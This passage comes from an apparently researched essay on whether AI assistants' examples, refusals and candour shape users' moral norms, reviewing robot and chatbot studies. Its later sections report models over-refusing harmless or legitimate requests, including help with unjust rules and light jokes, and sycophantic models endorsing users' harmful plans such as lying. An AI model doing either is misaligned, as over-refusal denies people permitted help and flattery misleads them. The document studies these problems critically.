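People who watch a machine act have to decide for themselves whether what they saw applies to them, whereas advice gives them a conclusion to accept or reject. This makes the influence of example harder to study, because researchers have to get a machine to do something a person could also do, and then give the observer a chance to do it to someone else.

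### A robot that gave away stickers

Peter, Kühne and Barco (2021), in *Can social robots affect children's prosocial behavior?*, had 61 children aged 8 to 10 take turns with a social robot at a game against a computer. After each of four rounds, they could give away stickers. Some children played with a robot that gave away many, and others with one that gave away few.

Children who watched the generous robot gave away more stickers. They also came to think that more children behave generously, which is a change in a descriptive norm. The share of children who gave anything at all differed between the two groups only in the first round, but the difference in how much they gave was clearest in the last round.

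The change in belief is the more surprising result, because the robot was not a child and what it did with its stickers was no evidence of what children do. Perhaps the children thought it was showing them how to play the game. Or the belief may have come from their own behaviour, since a child who has just given away stickers may assume that others would too. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by letting some children watch the robot but giving them no stickers, then asking what they think other children would do.

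Every child in the experiment played with one robot or the other. Without a group that played alone, the experiment can't show whether the generous robot made children kinder or the stingy one made them meaner. The first study of advice by Landes and colleagues had the same gap, which matters to developers in both cases. If only the stingy robot had an effect, a well-behaved machine would do no harm but wouldn't teach people to behave better.

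A robot can also affect sharing just by being there. Li, Liu and Pang (2025), in *The effect of a social robot on the sharing behavior*, counted the stickers that young children shared when a person, a robot or nobody was watching. Three-year-olds shared 1.59 on average when alone, 3.11 in front of a person and 3.59 in front of a robot. Five-year-olds shared about as much in front of the robot (3.11) as when alone (3.30), and they were less likely than the three-year-olds to think the robot had biological properties. The robot only watched, so the three-year-olds were responding to an audience rather than copying what it did.

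The sticker game mostly avoids this problem, because both groups had a robot present and only its generosity differed. Still, some children may have thought the generous robot expected them to give a lot, and tried to please it. In the nursery-school experiment, Bandura and colleagues removed the adult demonstrator before observing the children. Doing the same with the robot would show whether children copy it when it can no longer see them.

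### Adults freed by a robot

In a study with adults, Hu, Mehrotra and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Promoting Prosocial Interactions between Humans with Autonomous Agents*, had 401 Americans play an online game in which they collected tokens from rooms on a grid. During each 90-second round, one of the two players became trapped in a room, and the other could go in and reset the doors. The instructions did not mention this, and helping earned nothing. Each round brought a supposedly new partner, labelled as a robot or a human. (The "humans" replayed movements recorded from earlier players.)

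Some participants were trapped in the first two rounds, and their partner always freed them. In the last two rounds, they had a trapped partner. Among those whom robots had freed, 67 percent freed a human in the third round and 74 percent in the fourth. Among those whom humans had freed, the figures were 67 and 69 percent. Among participants who were never trapped, and so never received help, the figures were only 34 and 37 percent.

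Hu and colleagues suggest that the robots may have modeled how to behave in the game. They also offer a more mundane explanation, that a player who has been freed twice knows that freeing is possible. Of the reasons people gave for not helping, 32 percent were that they hadn't noticed the problem and 13 percent were that they didn't know they could help. When the researchers excluded 45 people who gave these reasons and had never helped anyone, the gap in the fourth round shrank from 37 percentage points to 29. Ignorance therefore explains some of the difference, but probably not all of it.

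A bigger problem is that these participants had been helped themselves. Reciprocity was the most common reason helpers gave, and someone can help the next person because they were helped, without learning anything about norms. The same problem affects studies in which people play economic games with generous bots. To test whether people learn from example alone, researchers would need to have participants watch a robot free a third player or pass by without helping. The robots were also far simpler than the bookkeeper's assistant, since they followed a path-finding script and couldn't talk.

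### Three robots and a line

Several machines behaving the same way might influence people more than one machine does. Psychologists study this with a test that Solomon Asch devised in 1951. A participant sits with several people who secretly work for the researcher, and everyone says aloud which of three lines is as long as a fourth. The answer is obvious, but on most trials the others all give the same wrong answer. In Asch's experiments, participants repeated the wrong answer on about a third of those trials.

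In *Children conform, adults resist*, Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018) repeated the test with three small humanoid robots in place of the other people. Of 60 adults, 20 answered alone, 20 answered after three humans and 20 answered after three robots. The humans' wrong answers clearly made adults less accurate, while the robots' had no detectable effect. In the group that heard humans, 83 percent of the adults' errors matched the answer they had just heard.

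Children aged 7 to 9 behaved differently. When the robots gave wrong answers, the 22 children who sat with them did worse than the 21 who answered alone, and 74 percent of their errors matched the robots' answer. They did no worse when the robots answered correctly, so the robots' novelty had not simply distracted them. Vollmer and colleagues acknowledge that the children may have been deferring to the adult who had put the robots there. The researchers also had no group of children who answered after other children, so they can't say whether a robot influences a child more or less than a classmate does.

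Adults seem less resistant in *Moral conformity in a digital world* (Bocian, Gonidis and Everett, 2024). Participants first read 20 short descriptions of dubious behaviour at home, such as a woman spanking her child with a spatula for getting bad grades, and decided whether each person was mainly good or mainly bad. About two weeks later they judged the same people again, after hearing three others give the opposite of the participant's original answer each time. When the others were real people, 103 Polish students changed their answers 43 percent of the time.

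Another 138 students, in Britain, did the second part in virtual reality with three human-looking avatars. The researchers told some that people in other rooms controlled the avatars, and others that the avatars ran on new algorithms. Participants changed 28 percent of their answers overall, 30 percent in front of the supposed humans and 26 percent in front of the supposed AIs. That difference was not statistically significant.

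Some of these changes would have happened without any avatars. The researchers chose cases that people find ambiguous and had nobody answer twice without pressure. Since the group always took the opposite side, every spontaneous change of mind counted as conformity. Bocian and colleagues reply that moral judgments are fairly stable, citing correlations of around 0.6 to 0.7 between answers given about a week apart. But if people choose each of two answers equally often, and the correlation between occasions is *r*, then a share (1 − *r*)/2 of them switch, or 15 to 20 percent at these correlations. The correlations may not carry over to two-way choices, and people would switch less on questions where one answer is much more popular. If the estimate is roughly right, though, spontaneous switching could account for more than half of the 26 percent.

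The paper's tests for individual cases don't help separate conformity from spontaneous switching, because they check only whether more people moved from "good" to "bad" than the other way. The group was pushing people in both directions, so heavy conformity could leave the totals unchanged. In the Polish study, 56 of 103 people changed their verdict on a cheerleader who booed her own school's team, and the test detected no net shift. The comparison between supposed humans and supposed AIs also becomes less informative, because if most of the switching was spontaneous, the four-point gap could be a large part of whatever influence remained.

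The two experiments may have produced different results because they tested different motives. In normative conformity, people go along with a group to be accepted, while in informational conformity they treat the group's answers as evidence. Anybody can see which line matches, so the main reason to give the wrong answer is to avoid standing out, and adults may not mind standing out among small robots. It is much less clear whether a woman who spanks her child is mainly a good person, so even a machine's opinion may seem useful as evidence. This explanation is consistent with Venerina and colleagues' study, in which one participant wondered what an AI could possibly do to them.

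An experiment that Bocian and colleagues cite doesn't fit the ambiguity explanation, however. It ran Asch's line test in virtual reality, and adults conformed to the avatars' wrong answers equally whether they believed people or computers controlled the avatars. Human appearance may therefore matter more than ambiguity. If so, the bookkeeper's assistant would exert little of the pressure Asch studied, because it usually has no face and no companions to agree with it. If ambiguity matters more, the assistant could still influence her on questions like whether a small error is worth a phone call. A control group that judged the spanking mother twice in private would be easy to add and would show how much conformity there is to explain.

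### Does it matter that the machine is an outsider?

The main objection to the idea that people learn norms from an assistant's example is that the assistant is outside the user's reference group, so the user wouldn't treat its conduct as evidence of how people behave. In the same way, nobody concludes from an automatic door that people hold doors for strangers.

A well-known experiment on human outsiders seems to support this. In *Contagion and Differentiation in Unethical Behavior*, Gino, Ayal and Ariely (2009) gave 141 Carnegie Mellon students five minutes to solve 20 number puzzles, at 50 cents for each one solved. Some students handed in their work for checking. The rest shredded their worksheets and paid themselves, so they could lie about how many they had solved. In some of these sessions, an actor stood up after about a minute, announced that he had solved everything and left with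 the full $10. He wore either a plain T-shirt or a University of Pittsburgh one.

When the actor looked like a fellow student, 9 of 37 participants claimed a perfect score themselves, compared with 1 of 28 when he wore the Pittsburgh shirt. Students who saw him cheat in the Pittsburgh shirt also claimed to have solved fewer puzzles than students who shredded their work without seeing anyone cheat. Gino and colleagues concluded that people copy insiders' misconduct and distance themselves from outsiders'. If the bookkeeper saw the assistant as an outsider, then watching it hide its errors would make the bookkeeper more candid.

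This experiment is too weak to support such a conclusion, because the researchers assigned whole sessions to each condition and had only 12 sessions for four conditions. On Many Co-Authors (2023), a website that records where the data behind Gino's joint papers came from, Ayal and Ariely both report that they never had the raw data and that none are available for reproducing the results.

Ayal defends the finding by citing other studies with similar results. One is *Following your group or your morals?* (Vives, Cikara and FeldmanHall, 2021), which reports three experiments with 1,358 people. Seeing an insider act immorally made people act more immorally, as Gino and colleagues had found. Ayal says the study showed that outsiders' misconduct made people behave better, but the paper's own summary reports that it had no effect.

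The largest experiment found that group membership made no difference. In *Group identity and peer effects in rule-following*, Bicchieri, Gächter and colleagues (2025) asked 7,033 people online to move a circle along one of two paths. One path paid $1 and the other 50 cents, and the stated rule was to take the one that paid less. Before choosing, participants watched the choices of seven earlier participants. The researchers had grouped people by whether they saw a dress in a photograph as blue and black or as white and gold, a division that in a pilot produced about as much favouritism as dividing Americans by political party. A single rule-breaker among the seven made participants more likely to break the rule, whichever group the rule-breaker came from.

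So an outsider's example can count. But even the outsiders in this experiment were people who had faced the same choice for the same money, so their behavior was good evidence of what someone in the participant's position does, however they saw the dress. The assistant is not in the bookkeeper's position, because it has no client to lose. The objection is therefore better based on the assistant's situation than on its group membership. An assistant's example should count for more with her when both stand to lose about as much by behaving well, though it's hard to think of many such cases.

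People may also follow bad examples from a wider range of sources than good ones. Bicchieri and colleagues describe an earlier experiment, published in 2022, in which people could give to a charity or take from it. Both good and bad examples influenced participants when they came from people they felt close to, but only bad examples did when they came from people they felt distant from. If users feel distant from assistants, an assistant that hides its errors could make hiding errors seem normal, while an honest one might have little effect. The experiment is only weak evidence for this, because its examples came from people rather than AI assistants.

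It would help to know whether people think human norms apply to machines. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, used Krupka and Weber's matching game with 2,658 people in Britain and the United States. In one experiment, participants rated ways of dividing £10, chosen either by a person or by a language model acting for that person. They rated the model's offers as less appropriate than a human's, although the most common response stayed the same. When the other player could refuse, participants also thought it more appropriate to reject a machine's offer than a human's.

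People seem to apply much the same rule to people and machines, but more strictly to machines. A user who thinks the assistant ought to share fairly can recognise when it follows or breaks that norm, which could help her learn from its example. But if she holds it to a stricter standard than she holds people, its good behaviour only meets what she expects of a machine, and is a poor guide to what she should expect of people.

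Users may also apply what they learn from one assistant only to other AIs. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) described an assistant, either a chatbot or a human, that deliberately installed malicious software at work to have an excuse for falling behind. In the first study, with 720 people, this lowered participants' moral view of other assistants of the same kind, in both the chatbot and human cases. In the second, with 684 people, the wrongdoer had a name. Participants still thought worse of AIs in general after a named AI's wrongdoing, but they did not think worse of humans in general after a named human's. Users who generalise so readily from one AI to the rest could easily see its behaviour as typical of AI rather than of people who do the same job.

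Children may draw these lines less sharply, which could help explain why they yielded to robots when adults did not. A child who thinks the same conventions apply to robots and people has less reason to dismiss a robot's example. In *When it is ok to give the Robot Less*, children thought it fairer to share unequally when a robot got the smaller portion than when a child did, and the difference grew with age. In *Equal Partners, Prioritized Lives?* (Zeng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), Chinese preschoolers gave humans and robots similar appropriateness ratings in scenarios about conventions, such as waiting in line. In moral scenarios, they thought it more appropriate to save a badly behaved human than a badly behaved robot. The researchers call this contrast between conventions and morals only suggestive, and neither study tested whether children copy what a robot does.

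### What a hundred admissions are worth

The reference-group objection is really a claim about how much weight an assistant's conduct gets, and a small calculation shows why the exact weight matters. Say the bookkeeper has seen 12 colleagues discover mistakes of their own, and 7 of them owned up. Going by this alone, she would estimate that 58 percent of colleagues admit their errors. Over the next few months she sees the assistant admit an error 100 times. If each of those episodes counts for a fraction *w* of a colleague, her new estimate is

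(7 + 100*w*) / (12 + 100*w*).

| Weight of each episode (*w*) | Calculation | Estimated share of colleagues who admit errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 107/112 | 96% |
| 1/20 | 12/17 | 71% |
| 1/100 | 8/13 | 62% |
| 0 | 7/12 | 58% |

If the objection is right, *w* is zero and she learns nothing about her colleagues. But even a small *w* can matter, because an assistant can provide far more examples than an office. If *w* is one-twentieth, the 100 episodes count for as much as five additional honest colleagues.

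A careful reasoner would probably stop well short of that. The original 12 observations came from 12 different people, whereas all 100 admissions came from one assistant. Watching one colleague own up 100 times would tell her a lot about that colleague but little about the others. Even if she counted the assistant as a full colleague, it would be only one more, which is the row for 1/100. She could justify a higher weight only if she thought the assistant represented many people, such as those whose writing it learned from. But she may not reason this carefully, and if honest admissions come to mind more easily after she has seen so many, her estimate could rise further than the evidence warrants.

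The experiments above don't give a value for *w*. The children in the sticker game changed their beliefs about other children after four rounds, so their *w* was above zero, unless they were generalising from their own generosity. For adults, the nearest evidence concerns what people learn from reports about other people. Dickinson and Villeval (2025), in *Belief Updating About Moral Norms*, told 450 Americans about a task in which people flip a coin ten times in private and earn more for each head they report. Participants judged the truth of four statements about how many people find over-reporting acceptable. They then received a series of hints, knowing that each had a three-in-four chance of being right.

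Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, someone who is 50 percent sure of a statement should be 75 percent sure after one hint that it is true. Participants moved in the right direction, but less than the rule prescribes. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, they did not give more weight overall to hints about the views of people who shared their politics. Their broader expectations about how others judge cheating hardly changed by the end. This may be weak evidence of stubbornness, because the statements were balanced between honesty and cheating and the hints could have cancelled out.

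If people are cautious even with explicit information about what others approve of, they will probably be more cautious with an assistant's behaviour, which is only indirect evidence of it. The influence also depends on how much a person has already seen, so a new employee who has watched 2 colleagues would be swayed more easily than one who has watched 50. Where people have little experience, their starting beliefs may rest on other things. *Should I Help a Delivery Robot?* (Chi, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2024) found that people's initial sense of whether helping a delivery robot is normal depended on how familiar they were with such robots and how socially intelligent the robots seemed.

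Researchers could directly measure *w*, the weight people give to one episode of a model's behavior relative to one human colleague. They would first show adults how 12 office workers had handled their own mistakes, 7 of whom owned up. The adults would then watch a language model admit errors in 100 episodes of someone else's work session, and be paid for accurately estimating what fraction of people in another office own up. If their estimate is *e*, then *w* = (12*e* − 7) / (100(1 − *e*)). For example, an estimate of 65 percent would mean that each episode counted about 1/44 as much as one colleague.

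A study could also vary the number of episodes. If participants' estimates kept rising between 10 and 100 admissions, they would be treating each one as new evidence about people. If the estimates levelled off early, they would be treating the assistant as a single individual whose character they had already worked out. Another group could watch the model hide its errors, to test whether a machine's bad examples influence people more than its good ones.

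## Refusals as signals of what is wrong

When the bookkeeper asks for an email that corrects the figure without admitting the mistake, the assistant might reply that it won't help her hide an error from a client. The refusal implies that hiding the error is wrong, though she never asked whether it was. Or the assistant might ask whether the email should sound formal or friendly. That question isn't about morality, but it implies that the email is an ordinary thing to want.

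*Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (Jackson and Williams, 2020) explains the second inference with the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation. People assume that a cooperative speaker asks only for information that is relevant and needed. An assistant that was going to refuse would not need to know the tone, so the bookkeeper concludes that it is willing to write some version of the email.

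A user who sees that an assistant will do something will conclude that it's acceptable only if she also believes the assistant would have objected to anything wrong. She wouldn't believe that of a known crook, but assistants are well known for refusing requests, which makes it easier to take their help as approval.

### Which computer should it knock over?

Jackson and Williams came to the subject through a flaw in robot software. When a spoken order was ambiguous, robots typically asked for clarification before checking whether the order was permissible. A robot told to punch "the student" would ask which student, even if it would never punch anyone. If it then refused to punch Alice, it would still seem willing to punch Bob.

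Williams, Jackson and Lockshin (2018), in *A Bayesian Analysis of Moral Norm Malleability during Clarification Dialogues*, tested the effect of clarifying questions with a written scenario. They asked 47 Americans to imagine a robot with some basic ethical training, standing in front of two computers that were important laboratory equipment. Participants answered three questions on 7-point scales, where 7 meant completely permissible or certain to obey. They then imagined telling the robot to destroy "the computer" and hearing it ask whether they meant the left one or the right one. Afterward, they answered the same three questions again.

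| Question | Mean before | Mean after | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would it be permissible for the robot to destroy one? | 2.38 | 3.83 | 1069 |
| Would the robot believe it permissible? | 3.13 | 4.62 | 1319 |
| Would the robot obey? | 4.15 | 5.17 | 1099 |

A Bayes factor is how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. Here it compares the hypothesis that ratings rose with the hypothesis that they didn't. Researchers usually treat a Bayes factor above 100 as extreme evidence, but it doesn't measure how much ratings rose or show why. Every participant imagined the same exchange, so answering twice could itself have contributed to the rise.

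Jackson and Williams added a control group and a real robot in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms* (2019). Their 58 participants first watched a video in which a person asked Pepper, a humanoid robot, whether Dan's experiment was still running. Pepper replied that it had been running all night and pointed to one of two computers. Participants rated how permissible they would find it for Pepper to knock a computer over, and how permissible they thought Pepper would find it. Half of them then saw the person ask Pepper to inspect "the computer", and half saw the person ask Pepper to knock it over. Pepper asked "which one?" in both videos, and everyone gave their ratings again.

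At first, participants clearly thought knocking over a computer was impermissible, with an average rating between 1.8 and 2.6. After the second video, ratings rose about one standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread) more in the knock-over group than in the inspection group, which is a large effect. The Bayes factor was 309.6 for participants' own views and 331.1 for what they thought the robot believed.

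In the control group, a clarification question about something harmless didn't have this effect. But the two groups also heard different orders. The other group heard someone who apparently works in the lab politely ask for a computer to be knocked over, and that alone could make it seem more permissible. Jackson and Williams acknowledge this and add that repeated exposure to the idea might have had the same result.

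In their 2020 experiment, eighty people watched someone alone in an office tell Pepper that they deserved a bonus and ask it to steal "the cash box". In one version, Pepper asked whether they meant the green one or the red one. In the other, it said it could not steal either one because stealing was forbidden. People who saw the refusal thought it less permissible for the robot to comply (Bayes factor 18.7). Since the request was the same in both versions, Pepper's reply must have made the difference.

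Everyone in that experiment heard a reply before rating the theft, so, as Jackson and Williams acknowledge, it can't show whether the refusal strengthened a norm or the question weakened one. If refusals only avoid weakening norms, an assistant could do as well by changing the subject.

The evidence about participants' own views (a Bayes factor of 18.7) was also much weaker than the evidence about what they thought the robot believed (12,924). Both figures come from one-tailed tests, which consider only the predicted direction and roughly double the factor when the data point that way. On the two-tailed test used in 2019, 18.7 would be about 9. So the reply greatly changed what people believed about Pepper, but had a smaller effect on their beliefs about stealing.

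### A weaker norm or a spare computer?

The title of the 2019 paper refers to weakened moral norms, but the key question was whether it was permissible for the robot to knock over a computer in that lab, and the answer depends on facts about the lab as well as on norms. Participants knew that one computer was running Dan's experiment and knew nothing about the other. When a person who knows the lab asks for a computer to be knocked over, and a robot that knows the lab asks only which one, participants could reasonably suspect that one of the computers is scrap. They could then accept knocking it over without changing their norms, just as people who see a firefighter smash a window don't conclude that smashing windows is fine.

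A rough calculation shows how much this could explain. Suppose people would rate destroying a valuable computer 1 and destroying a scrap one 7, and that their actual rating depends on the probability *p* that it is scrap:

rating = 1 + 6*p*.

The average rating of 2.38 in the 2018 study then corresponds to a 23 percent chance that the computer was scrap, and the later average of 3.83 to a 47 percent chance. If people's estimate of that chance doubled, it would produce the whole effect without any change in their norms. The standard deviation also grew, from 1.85 to 2.38, so some people probably changed their answers a lot and others hardly at all, as would happen if only some of them thought of an innocent explanation.

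This can't be the full explanation, however. The 2018 study told people that the computers were important, and they imagined giving the order themselves, so they could not have learned anything new about the computers from it. The cash box is stronger evidence, because nothing people could learn about the box would make it acceptable to *steal* it. But participants were still judging what a robot may do when ordered to, so some may have thought that a machine following orders does nothing wrong, without becoming more tolerant of human thieves.

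Jackson and Williams limit their formal hypothesis to norms "within the current context", and they leave for later work the question of whether people thought the computers were unimportant. Researchers could easily check this by asking participants what they think the computers are worth, and whether a student at another university may knock over a computer that is in use. If only the first answer changed, participants would have learned something about the lab. If the second changed too, the robot's question would have weakened a more general norm. But the ratings came straight after the videos and involved no behaviour, so even a change in both answers would not establish norm uptake.

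The distinction is less sharp for the bookkeeper. Her assistant has never been to her office, so she can't learn from its question about tone that this client doesn't care about errors. She may instead infer that firms send such emails all the time. That is a belief about facts, but it is also a descriptive norm, and she could act on it with every client.

### What the wording adds

Users can learn different things from a refusal depending on the reason given. *Teacher, Teammate, Subordinate, Friend*, by Wen, Han and Williams, gives the example of a student who asks a robot for the answer to question 7 during an exam. The robot could refuse without a reason, mention the exam, or say that a good teacher should not give students answers. The last reason is about the robot's role, so it leaves open whether the student was wrong to ask, or whether a classmate could help.

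A refusal can also cite a lack of ability. Hanson, Briggs and colleagues point out in *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully* (2025) that a robot that mentions only its weak arms may imply that the request was otherwise fine, while one that mentions only the norm may imply that it is capable of the act. Refusals can cite company policy too, which *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats as a separate category from ethics because citing policy places the responsibility for refusing outside the assistant.

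Here is how each kind of refusal might sound if the bookkeeper asked for her evasive email. The conclusions are plausible inferences that nobody has measured yet.

| Reason given | Possible wording | What she could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| None | "I can't help with that." | Something is wrong with the request, perhaps only technically |
| A norm | "The client relied on that figure, and hiding the error would mislead them." | It is wrong to hide errors from people who rely on one's work |
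| A role | "A good assistant doesn't help mislead a client." | The assistant has a duty, and she may have one too |
| Ability | "I can't open last week's report." | The email is fine, and she should paste in the report |
| Company policy | "My guidelines don't let me write this." | A company forbids it to its assistant, so she can write it herself |

The norm is the most useful of these to her because she can apply it to other cases, such as a late tax filing. Mentioning a role could also work if the assistant chose hers and said that a good bookkeeper tells clients about mistakes. In *Comparing Norm-Based and Role-Based Strategies*, which reports four experiments with 316 people, Wen, Kim and colleagues suggest that role-based language may work better when people also get a chance to reflect on ethical principles, and that practice afterwards may help.

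In one study, people usually preferred a robot that refused a command to state the norm that obeying would break. Hanson and colleagues showed 97 Americans videos in which someone told a small robot to push, drop or throw a cup onto a sleeping woman. The cup was empty, full of water or full of hot coffee. Each participant saw three of the nine combinations and chose the best of four refusals for each. Of the 291 choices, 132 were for a refusal that gave only the norm, 126 for one that gave both the norm and the robot's limited ability, 13 for one that gave only the limited ability, and 20 for one that gave no reason.

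The preference was as strong for an empty cup as for hot coffee. Some participants thought that mentioning ability weakened the moral point, while others hoped it would stop the person from asking again. Participants already thought the requests were wrong and were giving opinions about how a robot should talk, so their answers don't show that hearing the norm would change anyone's mind.

Chat assistants mostly give moral reasons when they refuse, at least when a request is plainly harmful. Li and colleagues sent 200 harmful requests to 16 AI models and used another model to classify the replies. Seventy percent of the refusals cited ethics, a category that included harm and illegality. Another 23 percent gave no reason, 6 percent cited policy and 1 percent cited inability. Older models were different. GPT-4o gave no reason in 92 percent of its refusals, whereas the newer Claude Opus 4.6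 cited ethics in 92 percent. So at least some newer assistants give their users much more explicit moral instruction than older ones did.

Chatbots also apologise less when they refuse, but their refusals still express moral judgment. Zappavigna (2025) found in *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’* that chatbot refusals began apologetically, then told users what was "important" and "not appropriate". Li and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90 percent of refusals, and those released in early 2026 in 4 percent or fewer.

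It isn't always desirable for a refusal to signal that a request is wrong. When requests concerned suicide or self-harm, about 40 percent of refusals still described the request or the intention behind it as wrong. Li and colleagues worry that this could deepen the shame of someone already in distress. An assistant can decline to give dangerous information without telling a suicidal person they are doing something immoral.

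### Disliking a refusal and learning from it

Users dislike being refused. *As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester et al., 2024) compared four styles of refusal in two studies. Participants found brief refusals with no reason the most frustrating and the least appropriate, and they generally appreciated refusals that diverted them to something else.

Refusals on ethical grounds are also unpopular. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed nearly 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter a prompt, read replies from two AI models and pick the better one. Ordinary replies won 36 percent of the time, refusals on technical grounds 16 percent and refusals on ethical grounds 8 percent. Ethical refusals won more often when they were longer or engaged more closely with the prompt.

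Many comparisons were ties, and a user who wants a joke will prefer the model that tells one, so an 8 percent win rate doesn't mean that 92 percent of users rejected the moral judgment. Users can also learn a norm from a refusal that annoys them, just as a driver who resents a parking fine still learns where not to park.

Pleasing users may even conflict with signalling a norm. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 people rate 3,840 replies to requests for which they had been given an innocent or a malicious motive. The refusals they disliked least were "partial compliance", in which the model offered vague general information and never said it was refusing. This had less than half the negative effect of a flat refusal. But a user who doesn't notice a refusal can't learn from it that anything was wrong.

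Zheng and colleagues also found that the model's reply strongly predicted what participants considered ethically appropriate, whatever motive they had been given. They conclude that a model's behaviour shapes users' ethical judgments. But participants were judging how the model should behave, not whether the requested act was right. The researchers had also checked that every reply was free of harmful content, so participants who saw a full answer also saw that the request had a harmless one. A simpler explanation is that they may have approved of answering for that reason.

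No published study appears to have measured users' own view of an act after a chat assistant refuses to help with it. The cash-box experiment comes closest, but its participants watched a robot refuse someone else. Li and colleagues studied only what models wrote and left the effects on users to future research. Researchers could have people make the same debatable request and randomly assign them to receive help, a practical question, a refusal citing a norm, a refusal citing company policy, or no reply. Participants would then rate the act when a *person* does it and guess how people outside the experiment had rated it. The second measure matters because users may see a refusal as a fact about the assistant rather than a sign of what their own reference group would think.

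### When an assistant refuses too much

If refusals do mark acts as wrong, then refusing harmless requests (over-refusal) marks harmless acts as wrong. In Pasch's data, 70 percent of the prompts that drew an ethical refusal did not trigger OpenAI's tool for detecting harmful content. Their topics included light-hearted jokes and cheating in video games. The tool misses some harmful content, so not all of these refusals were mistakes. Users judged refusals of unflagged prompts more harshly, with a win rate of 7 percent compared with 11 percent for refusals of flagged prompts. This may show that people distinguish between justified and unjustified refusals, but the other model was probably also more likely to refuse a flagged prompt, which would make its response easier to beat.

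*Blind Refusal* (Pattison, 2026) studied requests for help getting around rules that don't deserve obedience because they are unjust or absurd, come from an illegitimate authority, or allow a justified exception. Across 18 model configurations, models refused 75.4 percent of these requests, even when the requests raised no separate safety concern. In 57.5 percent of cases, models engaged with the reason the rule didn't deserve obedience but still declined to help. A user who took these refusals as moral guidance would learn that people must follow rules no matter who made them or what they require.

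Over-refusal could stigmatise harmless acts, or it could teach users to ignore refusals altogether. Which of these happens should depend on what the user knows about the assistant. Suppose the bookkeeper thinks there is an even chance that her request is wrong, and that the assistant refuses 90 percent of wrong requests and a share *b* of acceptable ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability that her request is wrong, given a refusal, is

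0.9 / (0.9 + *b*).

| Share of acceptable requests refused (*b*) | Chance the request is wrong, given a refusal | Chance the request is wrong, given help |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 10% |
| 45% | 67% | 15% |
| 75% | 55% | 29% |

If a user believes that an assistant refuses 5 percent of acceptable requests, but it actually refuses 75 percent, a refusal will make her 95 percent sure that her request was wrong when she should be only 55 percent sure. She will feel ashamed of asking, and may not ask anyone else. If she knows the true figure, a refusal will barely change her mind. The assistant's help will also reassure her less, because she knows it is worse at telling acceptable requests from wrong ones.

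New users should therefore be more prone to the first error. Experienced users can work out *b* from requests they already know are innocent, but they may then discount the assistant's refusals just as much on subjects where it refuses for good reason. If the assistant has lectured the bookkeeper about a harmless joke for the office party, she has less reason to listen when it won't help her mislead a client.

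## Candor, flattery and dishonesty

Users see how assistants handle unwelcome truths more often than they see refusals, because assistants have no reason to refuse most requests. Candor means volunteering such truths, including the truth about one's own errors. It differs from accuracy, because an assistant could answer all of a bookkeeper's questions correctly and still not mention that it had entered a payment twice. It also differs from politeness, because an assistant can tell her gently that her report is wrong, or be curt with her and not mention the error.

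Sycophancy can conflict with candor, though not every part of it does. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) divides sycophancy into uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement, and an excited assistant could still point out a wrong figure.

### A robot that admitted its mistakes

Nobody appears to have tested whether a candid chat assistant makes its users more candid with other people. The nearest evidence comes from *Vulnerable robots positively shape human conversational dynamics in a human–robot team* (Traeger, Sebo and colleagues, 2020), in which 153 people played a railway-building game on tablets in groups of three, with a small humanoid robot as each group's fourth player. In each of 30 rounds, every player laid a section of track, and the whole group failed if anyone's section was incomplete. The researchers rigged the game so that every player, including the robot, failed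 twice.

In some groups, the robot ended each round with a "vulnerable" remark. It might apologise for its mistake and add that robots make mistakes too, tell a story about its soccer team, or make a joke. In other groups, it gave neutral facts, such as how many rounds the team had completed, and never acknowledged its mistakes. In the remaining groups, it said nothing at the end of each round.

People with the vulnerable robot talked for an average of 254 seconds during the game, compared with 124 seconds with the neutral robot and 120 with the silent one. They talked mostly to each other and described their groups as more positive and more fun.

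People can talk more without being more candid. An earlier paper on the same game, *The Ripple Effects of Vulnerability* by Sebo, Traeger and colleagues (2018), comes closer to measuring candor. Across 35 teams, people who played with a vulnerable robot were more likely than those who played with a neutral one to explain their own failures to the group and to console teammates who had made mistakes. Players could have kept their failures to themselves, because each person's result appeared only on their own tablet.

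It is unclear how much courage participants needed to admit their failures. Traeger and colleagues report that participants felt responsible for them, but Sebo and colleagues say that most players at least partly suspected that the game was rigged. People can admit a failure more easily if they can blame the tablet. The robot also mixed its admissions with stories and jokes, and the jokes alone might have relaxed people enough to talk. Testing a robot that admitted its mistakes but told no jokes would show which of these mattered.

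The effect is probably weaker in a private chat than in this game. All three people heard the robot apologise, and each saw how the others reacted. They learned that this team forgives mistakes, which is an injunctive norm. The bookkeeper's colleagues have never heard her assistant apologise, so she can't learn from its apologies how they would react to one from her. The robot also shared the team's losses, but her assistant can't lose a client. The game is a better guide to an assistant that works in a team's shared channel, where everyone can read its admissions. However, the researchers measured behaviour only while the robot was in the room, so they did not test whether the effect carried over to how people treated anyone else.

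When a machine behaves well, people can also do less of the same themselves. In *The Influence of Robot Verbal Support on Human Team Members*, a robot joined two people from the same group and one outsider. When the robot verbally supported the outsider, the outsider contributed more. But the other two gave the outsider fewer of the small spoken signals that show someone is listening, apparently leaving the encouragement to the robot.

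### Taking the user's side

There is much more evidence about flattery. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, began by measuring how often 11 AI models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. They report that the models did so 49 percent more often than humans on average. This figure summarises three sets of prompts:

- On 3,027 general requests for advice, human advisers endorsed the user's action 39 percent of the time, and the models' rate was 48 percent higher.
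- On 2,000 posts from Am I the Asshole?, a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, the models sided with the user 51 percent of the time. The researchers had chosen only posts on which the forum's verdict went against the user.
- On 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, the models endorsed 47 percent. One user proposed to lie about having sent some documents earlier, and another to paste a former supervisor's signature onto some work.

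The "48 percent" is probably in percentage points, because the paper's chart shows each model's distance from the human rate. That would put the models at about 87 percent. If it is a relative increase, they were at about 58 percent.

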